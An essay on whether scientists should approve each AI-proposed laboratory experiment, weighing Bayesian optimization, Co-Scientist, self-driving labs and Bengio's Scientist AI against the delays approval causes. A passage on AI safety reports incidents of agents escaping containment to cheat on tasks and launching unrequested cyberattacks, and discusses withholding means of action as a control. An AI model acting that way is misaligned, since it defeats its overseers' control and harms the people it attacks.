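# Human Approval of AI-Proposed Experiments and Its Cost to the Speed of Discovery

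## How AI proposes experiments and people approve them

In many laboratories, a computer model now proposes the next experiments, and scientists decide which ones to run. Chemists use these models to tune reactions, materials scientists to search for new compounds, and drug researchers to pick candidates for testing. In the approval step, a person accepts, changes or rejects a proposed experiment before anyone runs it.

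Laboratories turned to models because there are too many possible experiments to search by hand. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical materials problem as having 5 to 15 variables, such as composition, processing temperature and heating time. Each round of experiments takes days to weeks and costs hundreds to thousands of dollars, so researchers test less than 0.1% of the options. A model that chooses experiments well reduces the number of rounds needed. The approval step uses up some of the time saved, and people disagree about how much, and about what the laboratory gains in return.

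### One turn of the cycle

The cycle starts with data, which may be the laboratory's earlier results, published measurements, or a few first trials spread across the range of interest. A model fitted to these data predicts the outcomes of untried experiments, and a scoring rule uses the predictions to rank proposals. A scientist reads the ranked list and decides which experiments go ahead. People or robots then prepare the samples, run the experiment and measure the result. Adding the new result to the data changes the model's predictions and the ranking of the next proposals.

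Chemists call this loop the design-make-test-analyze cycle. Automation has gone furthest in making and testing. According to *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), the remaining human decision comes between analysis and the next design, when someone has to review each round's results and decide what to make or measure next.

Co-Scientist, a Google system built on the language model Gemini, writes and ranks research hypotheses. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) used it to search a list of 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against cancer. They gave its thirty top-ranked candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, to oncologists, who picked five based on the likely biological mechanism. In laboratory tests, three of the five inhibited the viability of leukaemia cells. That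 is a good yield, but the tests were only a first check in cell lines. The laboratory tested only the oncologists' picks, so we don't know whether they were better than Co-Scientist's own top five.

### Four jobs for the human in the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" covers four different jobs. The first is comparing proposals and choosing among them, such as picking five out of thirty. The second is approving a proposal, which means deciding whether it is safe, affordable and sensible enough to run. A scientist can approve an experiment that she would never have chosen. The third is carrying out the experiment, and the fourth is watching it run and stopping it if something goes wrong, such as a blocked needle or a bad reading.

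Each of the four can be done by a person or a machine, more or less independently of the others. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, give two opposite examples. In one, a scripted robot dispenses liquids while a person selects every experiment. In the other, an optimization program selects every experiment while a person does the bench work. They split laboratory work into six decisions that a team may delegate (reaching the specimen, preparing it, selecting the next experiment, measuring, interpreting, confirming) and argue that these do not form a scale from less to more automation. Approval is not one of the six, though a laboratory could ask for it before any of them.

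In the leukaemia study, the oncologists chose and approved the experiments in one step, and laboratory staff did the rest. In the Toronto system of Liu and colleagues, a language-model agent chooses which samples to measure and an instrument measures them. A researcher gives permission beforehand and can stop everything at any time. When the agent requested a measurement before the researcher had switched on its permission to act, the control software blocked it.

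Any estimate of how much human approval slows discovery has to separate approval from manual work. Preparing samples by hand can take days, while approving an experiment may take minutes. If a laboratory finds that its people are slowing it down, the cause may be a lack of robots, in which case removing the approval step would save very little time.

### Bayesian optimization

Many laboratories rank proposed experiments with Bayesian optimization, which fits a probabilistic model to past results and uses it to choose the next experiment. This model, called the surrogate model, predicts the result of each possible experiment and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results, so its uncertainty is small near past experiments and grows with distance from them. A formula called the acquisition function then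 scores each possible experiment by how worthwhile it is to run next.

Suppose a chemist wants the temperature that gives the highest yield from a reaction. She has run it several times between 60 and 80 °C and never hotter. One common acquisition function, the upper confidence bound, adds to the predicted yield a multiple of the uncertainty:

score = predicted yield + κ × uncertainty

The number κ (kappa) sets how much the search values the unknown. With invented figures for three candidate temperatures:

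| Temperature | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Score, κ = 2 | Score, κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 70% | 2 | 74 | 71 |
| 80 °C | 74% | 3 | 80 | 75.5 |
| 100 °C | 66% | 12 | 90 | 72 |

With κ at 2, the method proposes 100 °C, the temperature with the lowest predicted yield of the three, because the prediction there is little more than a guess. At 80 °C the yield will almost certainly be between 68% and 80%, so the chemist can gain only a few points by running it again. At 100 °C it could plausibly reach the high eighties. If it comes out at 58% instead, she has used one experiment, the refitted model gives 100 °C a low prediction with little uncertainty, and the method proposes 80 °C next. Specialists call pursuing the best prediction exploitation and testing poorly known regions exploration. With κ at 0.5, the method exploits and picks 80 °C straight away; the choice switches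 to 100 °C when κ reaches about 0.9.

People make judgements before there is any proposal to approve, when they set κ, the range of temperatures and the quantity to maximize. Experts can also build their hunches into the model itself, as a later section describes. A reviewer who sees only the predicted yields will reject 100 °C as the worst of the three, which defeats the purpose of proposing it. To judge the proposal fairly she also needs the uncertainty, and with ten variables instead of one she cannot do the calculation by eye.

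### Ranking hypotheses in words

Language-model systems such as Co-Scientist rank hypotheses through debate. Some of Co-Scientist's agents write hypotheses and others criticize them. A ranking agent then compares the hypotheses in pairs through simulated scientific debates, and the winner of each debate gains points under Elo, the rating system used in chess. The final list is ordered by rating.

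An Elo rating reflects how often a language-model judge preferred an idea to other ideas. Unlike a predicted yield, it provides neither a forecast of what the laboratory will measure nor a margin of error for such a forecast. Gottweis and colleagues found that ratings kept rising as the system used more computation, across 203 research goals, and that the ratings seemed to agree with the preferences of human experts on 11 goals. The researchers call the expert comparison small and subjective, and neither finding is based on a comparison of ratings with experimental results.

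This method can address more questions than Bayesian optimization, which needs a defined search space and a measurable objective. Many scientific questions have neither. When asked how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread among different species of bacteria, Co-Scientist ranked first an explanation that a research group had already found in the laboratory but not yet published. A surrogate model over temperatures could not have produced that explanation. The approver reads an argument and its citations instead of a column of scores, which suits a scientist's training better but takes longer.

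*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) combines the two approaches. It uses a language model only to write candidate equations for the system under study. A Bayesian calculation then weighs the candidates against the data and selects the experiment for which their predictions differ most. In simulated chemistry, glucose control and nerve-cell problems, this method needed fewer experiments than the rival methods to reach a given accuracy. Simulations leave out the failed samples and instrument drift that occur in a real lab.

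### Four measures of speed

Decision latency is the time between a proposal being ready and a person deciding on it. Execution time is the time needed to make, run and measure an experiment after approval. In a loop that handles one experiment at a time, the two add up to nearly the whole length of a turn. A two-hour wait for a decision is under 3% of the turn if the experiment takes three days, and 92% if it takes ten minutes. Real execution times vary even more. Canty, Bennett and colleagues note in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that some measurements take seconds and others, such as testing how long a material lasts in open air, take years, so a model may have to propose several rounds before it receives any feedback.

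Throughput is the number of experiments completed per unit of time, while discovery rate is the number of useful, confirmed findings per unit of time. The two can move in opposite directions, but people often quote throughput as though it were discovery rate.

Suppose a laboratory runs 20 experiments a week, each approved by a chemist, and four look like successes. Its staff can check four results a week by remaking the sample and testing it on a different instrument. Half of them hold up, so the laboratory makes two discoveries a week. It then drops the approval step and runs 60 experiments a week, of which 12 look like successes. But the chemist had been rejecting proposals likely to give a false signal, and without her only a quarter of the apparent successes are real. Staff can still check only four a week, so the laboratory makes one discovery a week, half as many as before. If it had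 also tripled its capacity to check results, it would have made three a week and been better off without her approval. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the value of the approval step depends on how many results the laboratory can check.

A-Lab is a robotic facility in California that chooses and synthesizes inorganic materials. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes, its team published a correction in January 2026 that revised their claims about how novel the materials were and how the syntheses had turned out. The correction did not change the number of experiments the robots had run. A person approving each synthesis might have spotted a compound that was already known, but could not have spotted a result that the analysis would later misread. Xu and colleagues therefore want laboratories to report separate counts of experiments attempted, valid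 measurements, candidate claims selected from them, and findings independently confirmed. *The future of self-driving laboratories* (Hysmith, Foadian and colleagues, 2024) drew a similar lesson from the preceding decade, in which scaling up experiments or computation alone had not been enough to speed up materials discovery.

### Self-driving laboratories and the size of an approval

In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses experiments and robots carry them out in a loop. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves the name for laboratories where the results of one set of experiments determine the next, so robots alone do not qualify. He traces the design to Eve, a drug-screening robot he helped build. Laboratories described as "closed loop" often still need people to restock and repair the machines. The most autonomous kind, called a dark or lights-out laboratory,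 is meant to run for long periods with nobody present and no human sign-off on individual experiments. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that such a laboratory has to handle its own faults.

Automation of this kind does not settle how much a person approves at a time. Approval comes in three sizes.

The smallest unit a person can approve is a single experiment. *AIMBio-Mat* (Mei, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a platform for medical materials in which a model would rank candidate coatings or nanoparticles and a person would have to approve each experiment before it is run. The record would name the person who approved it.

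The next size is the batch, a set of experiments chosen together before any of their results are known, such as the oncologists' five drugs. Batches save the reviewer time but somewhat reduce how much is learned, a tradeoff discussed in a later section.

The largest unit of approval is the campaign, a series of experiments towards one goal within a stated search space and budget. In Liu and colleagues' system, the researcher gives one approval covering the goal, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the list of samples the agent may use. The agent works within those limits without further sign-off. In their trial, a search for the best oxidant for making a dye, the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analyzing 16 results. The trial also used batch approval, because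 chemists had reviewed the design of the 28-sample plate before the reactions ran.

### Three views

King grades scientific autonomy from 0 to 5, with people intervening less at higher levels. At level 2, a system may propose experiments, but people select and approve them and intervene repeatedly. At level 3, people set the objective, the available actions and the boundaries, and the system does the rest. At level 5, nobody intervenes in the discovery process. The scale does not address how much people should intervene, on which opinions differ.

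- **Approve every experiment.** A scientist should accept or reject each proposal before it runs, because somebody has to answer for it and because experts catch mistakes that models miss.
- **Approve none.** Once a laboratory can choose, run and check its own experiments, sign-off on each one costs more in delay than it returns in quality.
- **Approve only goals and limits.** People should set the aim, the budget and the boundaries, and the system should run freely inside them and call a person only when a stated condition is met, an arrangement known as supervision by exception.

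Nature Asia (2026) reports that the makers of two of the best-known hypothesis systems, Co-Scientist and Robin (a similar system for biology), both say a scientist would always be in the loop. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) holds users responsible for any decision they make with its output. Neither statement specifies how much work a single approval should cover. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) calls full autonomy the standard to aspire to for laboratories that own their equipment, but an unacceptable operational risk at national facilities that many research teams share, where a failure is expensive and every user's experiment is different.

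Much of the disagreement depends on questions of fact. If execution takes up most of a discovery cycle, dropping the approval step saves little time, which removes the main argument for requiring no approval. If experts choose no better than the algorithm, safety and accountability are the only reasons left to approve every experiment. Other questions are how much a person can sensibly approve at once, and whether a reviewer with two hundred proposals still reads them. Laboratories cannot drop some approvals because the law or an ethics committee requires them. A company may find it hard to keep the others if its rivals have stopped requiring them.

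## The case for keeping each experiment under a scientist's approval

The most developed argument for keeping experiments under human control comes from AI safety. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, worries about AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to use powerful AI in science without building such a system. Its design is a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which would explain data and predict results but have no goals of its own and no means of acting in the world.

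### The Scientist AI research cycle

The cycle starts with existing data. The system generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability, which is higher for theories that fit the data and are short to state. Because it keeps all the plausible theories, its predictions stay uncertain wherever the theories disagree. A second component proposes experiments likely to tell the theories apart. "Humans can then perform or simulate the sampled experiments," Bengio and colleagues write, and the results join the data for the next round.

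An experiment can be valued by its expected information gain, which is how much its result would reduce, on average, the uncertainty about which theory is right. Suppose a chemist thinks two theories of a reaction are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. In one experiment, theory A gives a colour change a 90% chance and theory B gives it 10%. Either result would leave her 90% sure of one theory, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. In another experiment, both theories give a colour change an 80% chance. The colour change will probably appear, but neither result would help her choose between the theories, so the expected gain is zero.

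Nobody can list every possible experiment, so the design includes a trained generator that draws experiments at random, favoring the more informative ones. The generator would learn from imaginary trials in which the system picks an experiment, picks a theory in proportion to its probability, and predicts what the experiment would show if that theory were true. Because the generator samples instead of always returning the best experiment, the scientist would get a varied set to choose from. The system would also screen out its own dangerous or unethical proposals.

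All this is still a plan. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero aims to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and they will first be used to block harmful actions by other AI systems. Laboratory results from the research cycle are further off.

### Withholding the means of action

Bengio and colleagues break agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to learn and reason. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, as when a chess program prefers winning. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can't move, has none, however intelligent they are. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one of them prevents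 most of the danger.

Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, an intelligent system trained to make predictions without pursuing goals. Its only action would be to output probabilities. Removing the goals should be enough by itself, but training might still produce unintended ones, so the researchers want a second barrier. People provide that barrier by running the experiments, because a system that can only make suggestions needs somebody to carry them out. A system that controls pumps, furnaces and a purchasing account could act on a bad goal unaided.

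The barrier matters more for AI systems that already behave as though they had goals. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) discusses a run of incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He traces this behaviour to training, in which models first learn to imitate text written by people with goals and are then rewarded for getting results through reinforcement learning. He expects the incidents to become more severe as models become more capable, unless developers change how they train them. If he is right, a laboratory that takes proposals from a language-model agent cannot assume the agent has no goals, but it can still withhold the means to act on them.

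This reasoning is much weaker for ordinary Bayesian optimization, because a surrogate model that scores reaction temperatures has no wider understanding of the world with which to pursue a goal. Bengio and colleagues allow that a narrow agent, confined to its own domain, might be safe enough to operate a drug-discovery robot, preferably with Scientist AI as a guardrail. Their argument is also more about who carries out experiments than who approves them. A chemist doing the bench work has to decide to run each experiment, and that decision serves as approval, but when robots do the work, that control remains only in the approval step.

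In March 2026, LawZero's researchers reduced the AI's role further. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that neither performs experiments nor looks for new ones. When two theories fit the data equally well, it averages their predictions and leaves the question open. The 2025 design had a component dedicated to finding the experiment that would settle such a question, but in the 2026 design a person has to decide to settle it.

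By July LawZero was also working out how a system built around the predictor could act. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) put any action in separate code that people can audit. A guardrail withholds an output if releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls agentic extensions the institute's current direction of research. So Bengio's institute does not hold that a person must approve every experiment forever.

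In the July paper, Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a predictor capable of causing harms that take many coordinated errors. The proof does not cover human misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, or isolated honest mistakes, so an approver still has work to do. In a chemistry laboratory, one wrong prediction that a mixture is stable can be enough to injure someone, and a chemist reading the proposal might catch the mistake. She would find it harder to catch a harm spread over many experiments, because she approves them one at a time, and the July paper warns that individually acceptable outputs could add up to something unacceptable.

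### What scientists know and the model does not

Even a perfect reasoner is limited by its data. The July guarantee is relative to the best conclusions the data support, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data contain enough to recognize the relevant hazards. A perfect reasoner could also miss everyday facts about a laboratory if its data left them out.

Suppose the lamp in a spectrometer begins to fail, and yields start to read eight points too high. The surrogate model is fitted to these readings as if they were correct and shows a promising peak, so the method proposes five more experiments around it. A technician who has used the instrument for years sees a yield that makes no chemical sense, rejects all five proposals and changes the lamp. King lists this kind of troubleshooting among the abilities that AI scientists need, meaning that after a failed experiment the system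 should work out whether the hypothesis is wrong or whether the fault lies in the procedure, a reagent, the instrument or the analysis.

King also observes that people decide in advance which actions and measurements today's systems can choose from. His robot scientist Adam could choose only among growth experiments. If looking at the cells under a microscope would be informative but isn't among a system's options, a scientist has to think of it.

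Chemists know which compounds on a list will fall apart in moist air. A model may lack this knowledge, partly because chemists rarely publish their failures. Chemists also have a sense of which results would matter. Xu and colleagues point out that experts guided Co-Scientist's leukaemia tests as well as choosing the drugs, so the successes are partly theirs.

Scientists could give the model much of this knowledge before it proposes anything, by excluding the unstable compounds or flagging the faulty instrument. Where they can, approving each experiment is a slow way to pass on the same facts repeatedly. The case for approval therefore depends on knowledge that scientists recall only when they see a particular proposal. Comparisons between expert and algorithmic choices, which a later section covers, give some idea of how useful that knowledge is.

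### Somebody to answer for it

Judging whether an experiment is worth doing takes more than predicting its result. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* grants that an AI predictor could estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle, but would not care about the principle. Fornasiere and colleagues write that scientists' work reflects the questions and interests that affect human life. They call this partiality "a condition of responsibility" and doubt that AI is ready for that responsibility. On this view, a person has to decide whether the knowledge an experiment is likely to produce justifies using an animal or the last of a patient's tissue sample.

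Scientists' responsibility for published results is a weaker reason for them to approve every experiment. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts how A-Lab's correction followed questions from outside researchers. The scientists had to answer for their paper, and they could do so without having approved each synthesis. Factory managers likewise answer for thousands of operations they never see.

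No later correction can undo an explosion or restore a used-up sample, so it makes sense to have someone review the plan beforehand with the power to reject it. This reason is strong for hazardous or irreversible work and weak for the fortieth run of a harmless reaction at a slightly different temperature.

### What approval may cost

People who want every experiment approved usually need one more premise, that approval costs little because laboratory work is slow. For a loop that runs one experiment at a time, a short calculation shows when the premise holds. Let L be the decision latency and E the execution time, and suppose a reviewer raises the share of experiments that end in a useful, confirmed finding from p to q. With approval, the laboratory makes q/(L + E) discoveries per hour. Without it, the figure is p/E. Approval therefore speeds up discovery when

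q/p > 1 + L/E

If an experiment takes three days and the reviewer's decision takes two hours, she has to raise the share of experiments that are useful by only about 3% to make up for the delay, for example from 20% to 20.6%. If the experiment takes ten minutes, she has to make that share thirteen times as large, which is impossible if it starts at 20%.

The premise therefore holds in a laboratory that anneals samples for days, but fails in one that measures a new mixture every few minutes with nobody available to decide. Liu and colleagues' agent ran its dye search in eight and a half hours, and a hypothetical two-hour wait before each of the 13 samples would have added 26 hours. Safety and accountability may still justify such a delay, but the laboratory would make fewer discoveries in the same time. A later section covers how long real laboratories spend waiting.

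### Lending the machine hands

If the scientist runs whatever experiment is at the top of the AI's list, she controls the equipment but decides nothing. Critics can then object that she only carries out the AI's choices, which gives it the means of action it was supposed to lack.

Bengio's own account of agency supports the objection. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which he wrote with colleagues, acknowledges that a system confined to an isolated computer can still affect the world through its human operators. It also describes how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, even by accident, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers, and feeding the results back in. A laboratory that asks for the next experiment, runs it without thinking, and returns the data is doing nearly the same thing.

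One difference is that the laboratory asks for an experiment that distinguishes between theories, not for a way to bring about some outcome. Bengio and colleagues would also give the system no memory between queries and exclude from those queries any experiment that tampers with the source of the data. If all this works, letting the system carry out experiments itself does little harm. But in that case the protection comes entirely from the system's lack of goals, and the scientist's approval adds nothing to it. Laboratories that use agents trained in the way Bengio criticizes don't have that protection.

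A better argument for requiring approval is that a scientist can refuse an experiment, unlike someone who only carries out instructions. Her approval matters only if she can realistically refuse, which depends on how the laboratory arranges the decision.

The scientist needs reasons she can check. A score of 0.53 bits alone gives her nothing specific to dispute. If she also sees that theory A predicts a colour change and theory B does not, she can object that the dye changes colour in air anyway. Bengio and colleagues want users to be able to question any part of an explanation in more depth, though they expect that some good predictions, like an expert's intuitions, can't be fully explained. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a design in which a generator states its causal claims in words and a separate estimator estimates how probable they are. Fluent reasons can still be wrong, so the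 scientist also needs evidence from outside the system, such as a control experiment or an old notebook, to check them against.

The scientist needs the power to refuse. The software has to wait if she does not answer, and her manager must not count a rejected proposal as lost throughput. She also has to be able to refuse before the work starts. Bengio and colleagues note in the July paper that withholding an output is the cautious choice only where doing nothing is safe. A chemist who stops an experiment halfway by switching off the cooling, for example, may cause an accident.

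Finally, she needs time to review each proposal. At ten minutes per proposal, 20 proposals a week take her three hours and twenty minutes, but 200 proposals a day would take more than 33 hours a day. A laboratory working at that rate needs at least five full-time reviewers, or it has to let one person approve more than one experiment at a time.

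## The case for letting the laboratory run without approval

A robotic laboratory can work at night and on Sundays, when the person who approves its experiments is off duty. "Materials development, which is so important for society, is just too slow," says Gerbrand Ceder, the materials scientist who runs A-Lab, in Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*. At A-Lab's launch, Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023) described a system whose robots ran around the clock and which made its decisions "without human interference" once researchers or their AI agents had picked a target material.

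In *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), Ross King, the inventor of Eve, says he expects autonomous laboratories to investigate living things much faster than anyone can today. His colleague Ievgeniia Tiukova says in the same article that existing knowledge about yeast alone "is too much information for a human to analyse". If she is right, a person who approves an experiment based on all that information cannot check most of the reasoning behind it. According to *Representation of research hypotheses*, King's earlier robot Adam could start about 1,000 new experiments a day, far more than one person could review.

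A laboratory can sometimes run overnight and still keep human approval. In *Inside a Self-Driving Lab for Materials Discovery*, a materials scientist describes a search for new laser molecules in which robots made, purified and measured about 15 a day. A chemist working by hand can need days or weeks for one. The researchers left the robots running overnight and read the data in the morning, but they had designed 252 candidates themselves, picked 51 with the help of calculations, and arranged the batches.

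Advocates also value the record a machine leaves. King's group argued in *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* (2011) that a robot scientist produces full documentation as a by-product of how it works, since software can log everything it does. A chemist's reasons for rejecting a proposal often go unrecorded. But the same log can hold her decisions, so this is a stronger argument for having her write down her reasons than for removing the need for her approval.

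### The Chalmers yeast study

King's group has tested how far a laboratory can get without scientific guidance from people. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (2026), Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden connected Eve to language-model agents and gave the system baker's yeast to study.

The software searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns and used earlier measurements to link them to amino acid levels inside the cells. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, such as that cells low in the amino acid arginine resist lithium poorly. For each of the hypotheses with the greatest statistical weight, one language-model agent wrote several test plans, another chose the best, and a third turned it into machine-readable instructions. Robots then grew yeast under stress for 20 hours, with and without an added nutrient, and measured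 growth and the chemicals in the cells, and software did the statistical analysis.

Brunnsåker and colleagues report nine hypotheses. The table gives the predicted and measured effect of each added nutrient on the yeast's resistance to the stress.

| Nutrient added | Stress | Predicted resistance | Measured resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower |
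| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Higher | Higher |
| Lysine | Concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher, but a control nutrient did more |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower, but a control nutrient did the same |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | Little change |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | Little change |
| Proline | Formic acid | Lower | No decrease |

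Three predictions were correct, and three were the opposite of what happened. The hypotheses also assumed that the added nutrient would build up inside the cells, and only the caffeine hypothesis was right about both the effect and the buildup. A wrong prediction could still be informative. Lysine strongly protected the yeast against concentrated sugar, which earlier work had given little reason to expect.

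The aminoadipate result is the best example of the system learning from its own work. An earlier formic acid experiment had contradicted the system's hypothesis, so the software searched the data from that experiment for chemicals associated with better growth. Aminoadipate was the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock. In the follow-up, it partly protected the yeast from formic acid, which nobody had shown before, though both substances are so toxic on their own that the effect may be partly an artefact. The system tested the last hypothesis in the table without a new experiment, because its database already had suitable data.

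The study had no comparison group of yeast biologists choosing from the same 1,933 hypotheses, so they might have done better or worse than three out of nine. It also used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and current models are far more capable.

People still mixed the stock solutions, prepared reference samples, sometimes carried plates between machines, and moved files between computers that shared no network. The laboratory's rules also required a person to check that each plan was safe before approving it for the robots. Nobody had to judge whether the experiment was worth doing, and Brunnsåker and colleagues write that people don't need to contribute ideas beyond defining the system's scope and limitations. They think other agents could eventually do the safety check by consulting chemical databases, but describe this as work in progress.

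King told Wik that people remain essential to science for setting priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and ensuring ethical oversight. He did not include choosing individual experiments.

### How one pause delays every later result

In a loop, a pause before one experiment delays every experiment after it. Suppose each experiment takes 20 hours, like the yeast cultures, and the laboratory runs one at a time. Suppose also that a reviewer works from nine to five, Monday to Friday, and decides instantly during those hours. The run that starts at nine on Monday finishes at five on Tuesday morning and waits four hours for her. The Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday runs also wait four hours each. Friday's run finishes at five on Saturday morning and waits 52 hours.

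The laboratory completes five runs a week and is idle for 68 hours. It would complete 8.4 runs a week without the reviewer. Although each decision takes her only a moment, the fifth result arrives 16 hours late, the sixth 68 hours late and the fiftieth 26 days late. The average wait is 13.6 hours per run, so by the formula in the previous section, she has to raise the share of useful experiments by 68% to make up for the delay.

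These delays add up, but they compound only if findings speed up later work. Suppose each completed run makes a laboratory's methods 1% better. After ten weeks, the unattended laboratory has done 84 runs and its methods are 2.3 times as good as at the start, while the laboratory that waits for approval has done 50 runs and its methods are 1.6 times as good. This compounding is the strongest reason to care about small pauses, and it applies to a laboratory whose results feed directly into its next project, as the aminoadipate experiment grew out of an earlier one.

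The argument is weaker for much research. A search for the best reaction temperature usually makes its large gains early, so the fiftieth result may be barely better than the fortieth, and delaying it may matter little. The reviewer could also approve a batch of three runs on Friday afternoon to cover the weekend, though the laboratory would learn somewhat less from them. An unattended weekend is also productive only if nothing breaks.

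### What human-written rules hold back

People slow a self-driving laboratory through the rules they write into it, as well as by requiring approval. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* that the first generation of these laboratories stayed narrow partly because it relied on "human-curated heuristics", rules of thumb that researchers wrote into the software. A rule that suits one family of materials may be useless for another, and it also removes options from the search. For example, chemists making nanoparticles might fix the order in which a robot adds the ingredients and let the algorithm vary only the amounts. NanoChef, a method by some of the same researchers, searches over the order as well.

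Lee and colleagues also find a bottleneck after the AI proposes an experiment. In most workflows, an expert has to translate the AI's suggestion into steps that a machine can follow, which takes time and introduces mistakes. Google researchers removed that step in a test published in August 2026, which the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) covered in *惊！AI开始亲自动手做实验了*. They described their home-built furnace to a Gemini model, which wrote a recipe and the code to run it within minutes. The furnace grew single-layer crystals of three semiconductors, each on the first attempt, including two that the researchers had never grown on it before.

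The 2026 review supports dropping approval less than these passages suggest. It warns that generative models trained without chemical knowledge often propose unsafe or impossible experiments, and it praises methods that build in such knowledge. It also recommends that laboratories pause for expert review when data look anomalous, safety is in doubt or an experiment would use up something valuable. The review objects to rigid rules and manual translation, and a laboratory could fix both while a scientist continued to approve experiments.

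### Three premises

Anyone who wants to drop the approval step has to assume that machines can carry out the experiments, that the algorithm chooses at least as well as a scientist, and that errors have minor consequences and can be reversed.

The Chalmers and Google tests support the assumption for machines that grow yeast and crystals, but it doesn't hold everywhere. The laser researchers' robots could make and measure molecules, but the automated workflow still didn't include building a working device or testing how long it lasts.

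The argument holds even if the algorithm chooses experiments somewhat less well than the reviewer. In the 20-hour example, the unattended laboratory completes 68% more runs. If 20% of the reviewer's experiments give useful results, the algorithm alone needs a rate of only 12% to produce as many, provided the laboratory can check the extra candidates. A later section examines whether algorithms do match experts. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (2026) gives an early sign that an unattended system's conclusions can hold up, noting that manual experiments later confirmed Adam's conclusions about yeast genes.

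Whether errors are cheap and reversible depends on what goes wrong. Consider a failed synthesis, a contaminated cell line and a wasted rare sample.

A failed synthesis usually does little harm, unless the reaction itself is dangerous. The Google team also looked for a safer way to make a layered material called an MXene. The AI produced 272 proposals, researchers chose among the top-ranked ones, and after 25 rounds they had crystals that closely resembled the target. Only 11.5% of attempts to repeat the result worked, mainly because a poor seal let oxygen into the furnace. After the team replaced seals, cleaned the tube and improved maintenance, 68% worked. Each failure used up some powder and furnace time. Approving every recipe would not have prevented the failures, because the recipe was sound. As with the failing spectrometer lamp in the previous section, an unattended system could misidentify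 the cause, in this case by attributing the effects of a leak to the recipe.

A contaminated cell line does far more damage. Bacteria or foreign cells can spread through a shared incubator, and when someone notices, the laboratory may have to discard weeks of cultures and distrust every result since the contamination began. It can start again only if it kept clean frozen stocks. So the premise fails here, but approval is a poor remedy, because contamination usually enters when people or robots handle the cells, and a reviewer can't foresee it from a sensible plan. Robots may be safer than people. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (2025) describes one that kept mammalian eye cells growing over long periods without contamination. Routine tests and separate incubators would protect the cells better than requiring approval for each experiment.

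The case for letting the laboratory run without approval is weakest when samples are rare and cannot be replaced, even if the algorithm is good. Suppose a chemist has isolated enough of a compound from a sea sponge for ten tests. Running them in one week instead of three gains her little, and each badly chosen test wastes a tenth of the material. Since faster decisions would not let her run more tests, approval is worthwhile whenever the reviewer improves the choices at all.

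A laboratory that kept approval only for scarce samples and hazardous reactions would need a reliable way to recognize them before the robots start.

### Repair is not approval

Critics object that "autonomous" laboratories depend on people to keep running. Sisson (2026) visited A-Lab after midnight for the Scientific American report *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the robots often can't recover by themselves. An alert goes to a graduate student, who can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. Early on, Ceder's team had to rig up a fake finger so that the robots could start one of the machines.

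A-Lab is typical in this. Lee and colleagues know of no self-driving laboratory that can clean up a spill, put a faulty robot arm back in place or reroute a sample on its own. They say existing systems generally shut down completely even for minor faults. NC State University's *SDL Futures Workshop Report* (2025) predicts that companies adopting these laboratories will need staff to build and maintain them.

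Supporters can accept all this and still want to drop approval, because a student who clears a jam doesn't decide whether the experiment was worth running. Approval also delays every run, while repair delays only the faulty ones. If one run in ten jams and then stands for six hours, the average repair delay is 36 minutes per run, compared with 13.6 hours for approval in the office-hours example. Better robots would shorten the repair delay but not the wait for approval.

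The distinction between keeping the equipment running and approving experiments can blur at night. If a powder runs out, the student on call might change the experiment by loading a substitute, or reject the sample by telling the system to skip it. Either way, she is making an approval decision while half asleep and without having read the proposal. A laboratory that wants to keep the two jobs separate has to limit what the person on call may do, for example by letting her restart or stop a run but not alter it.

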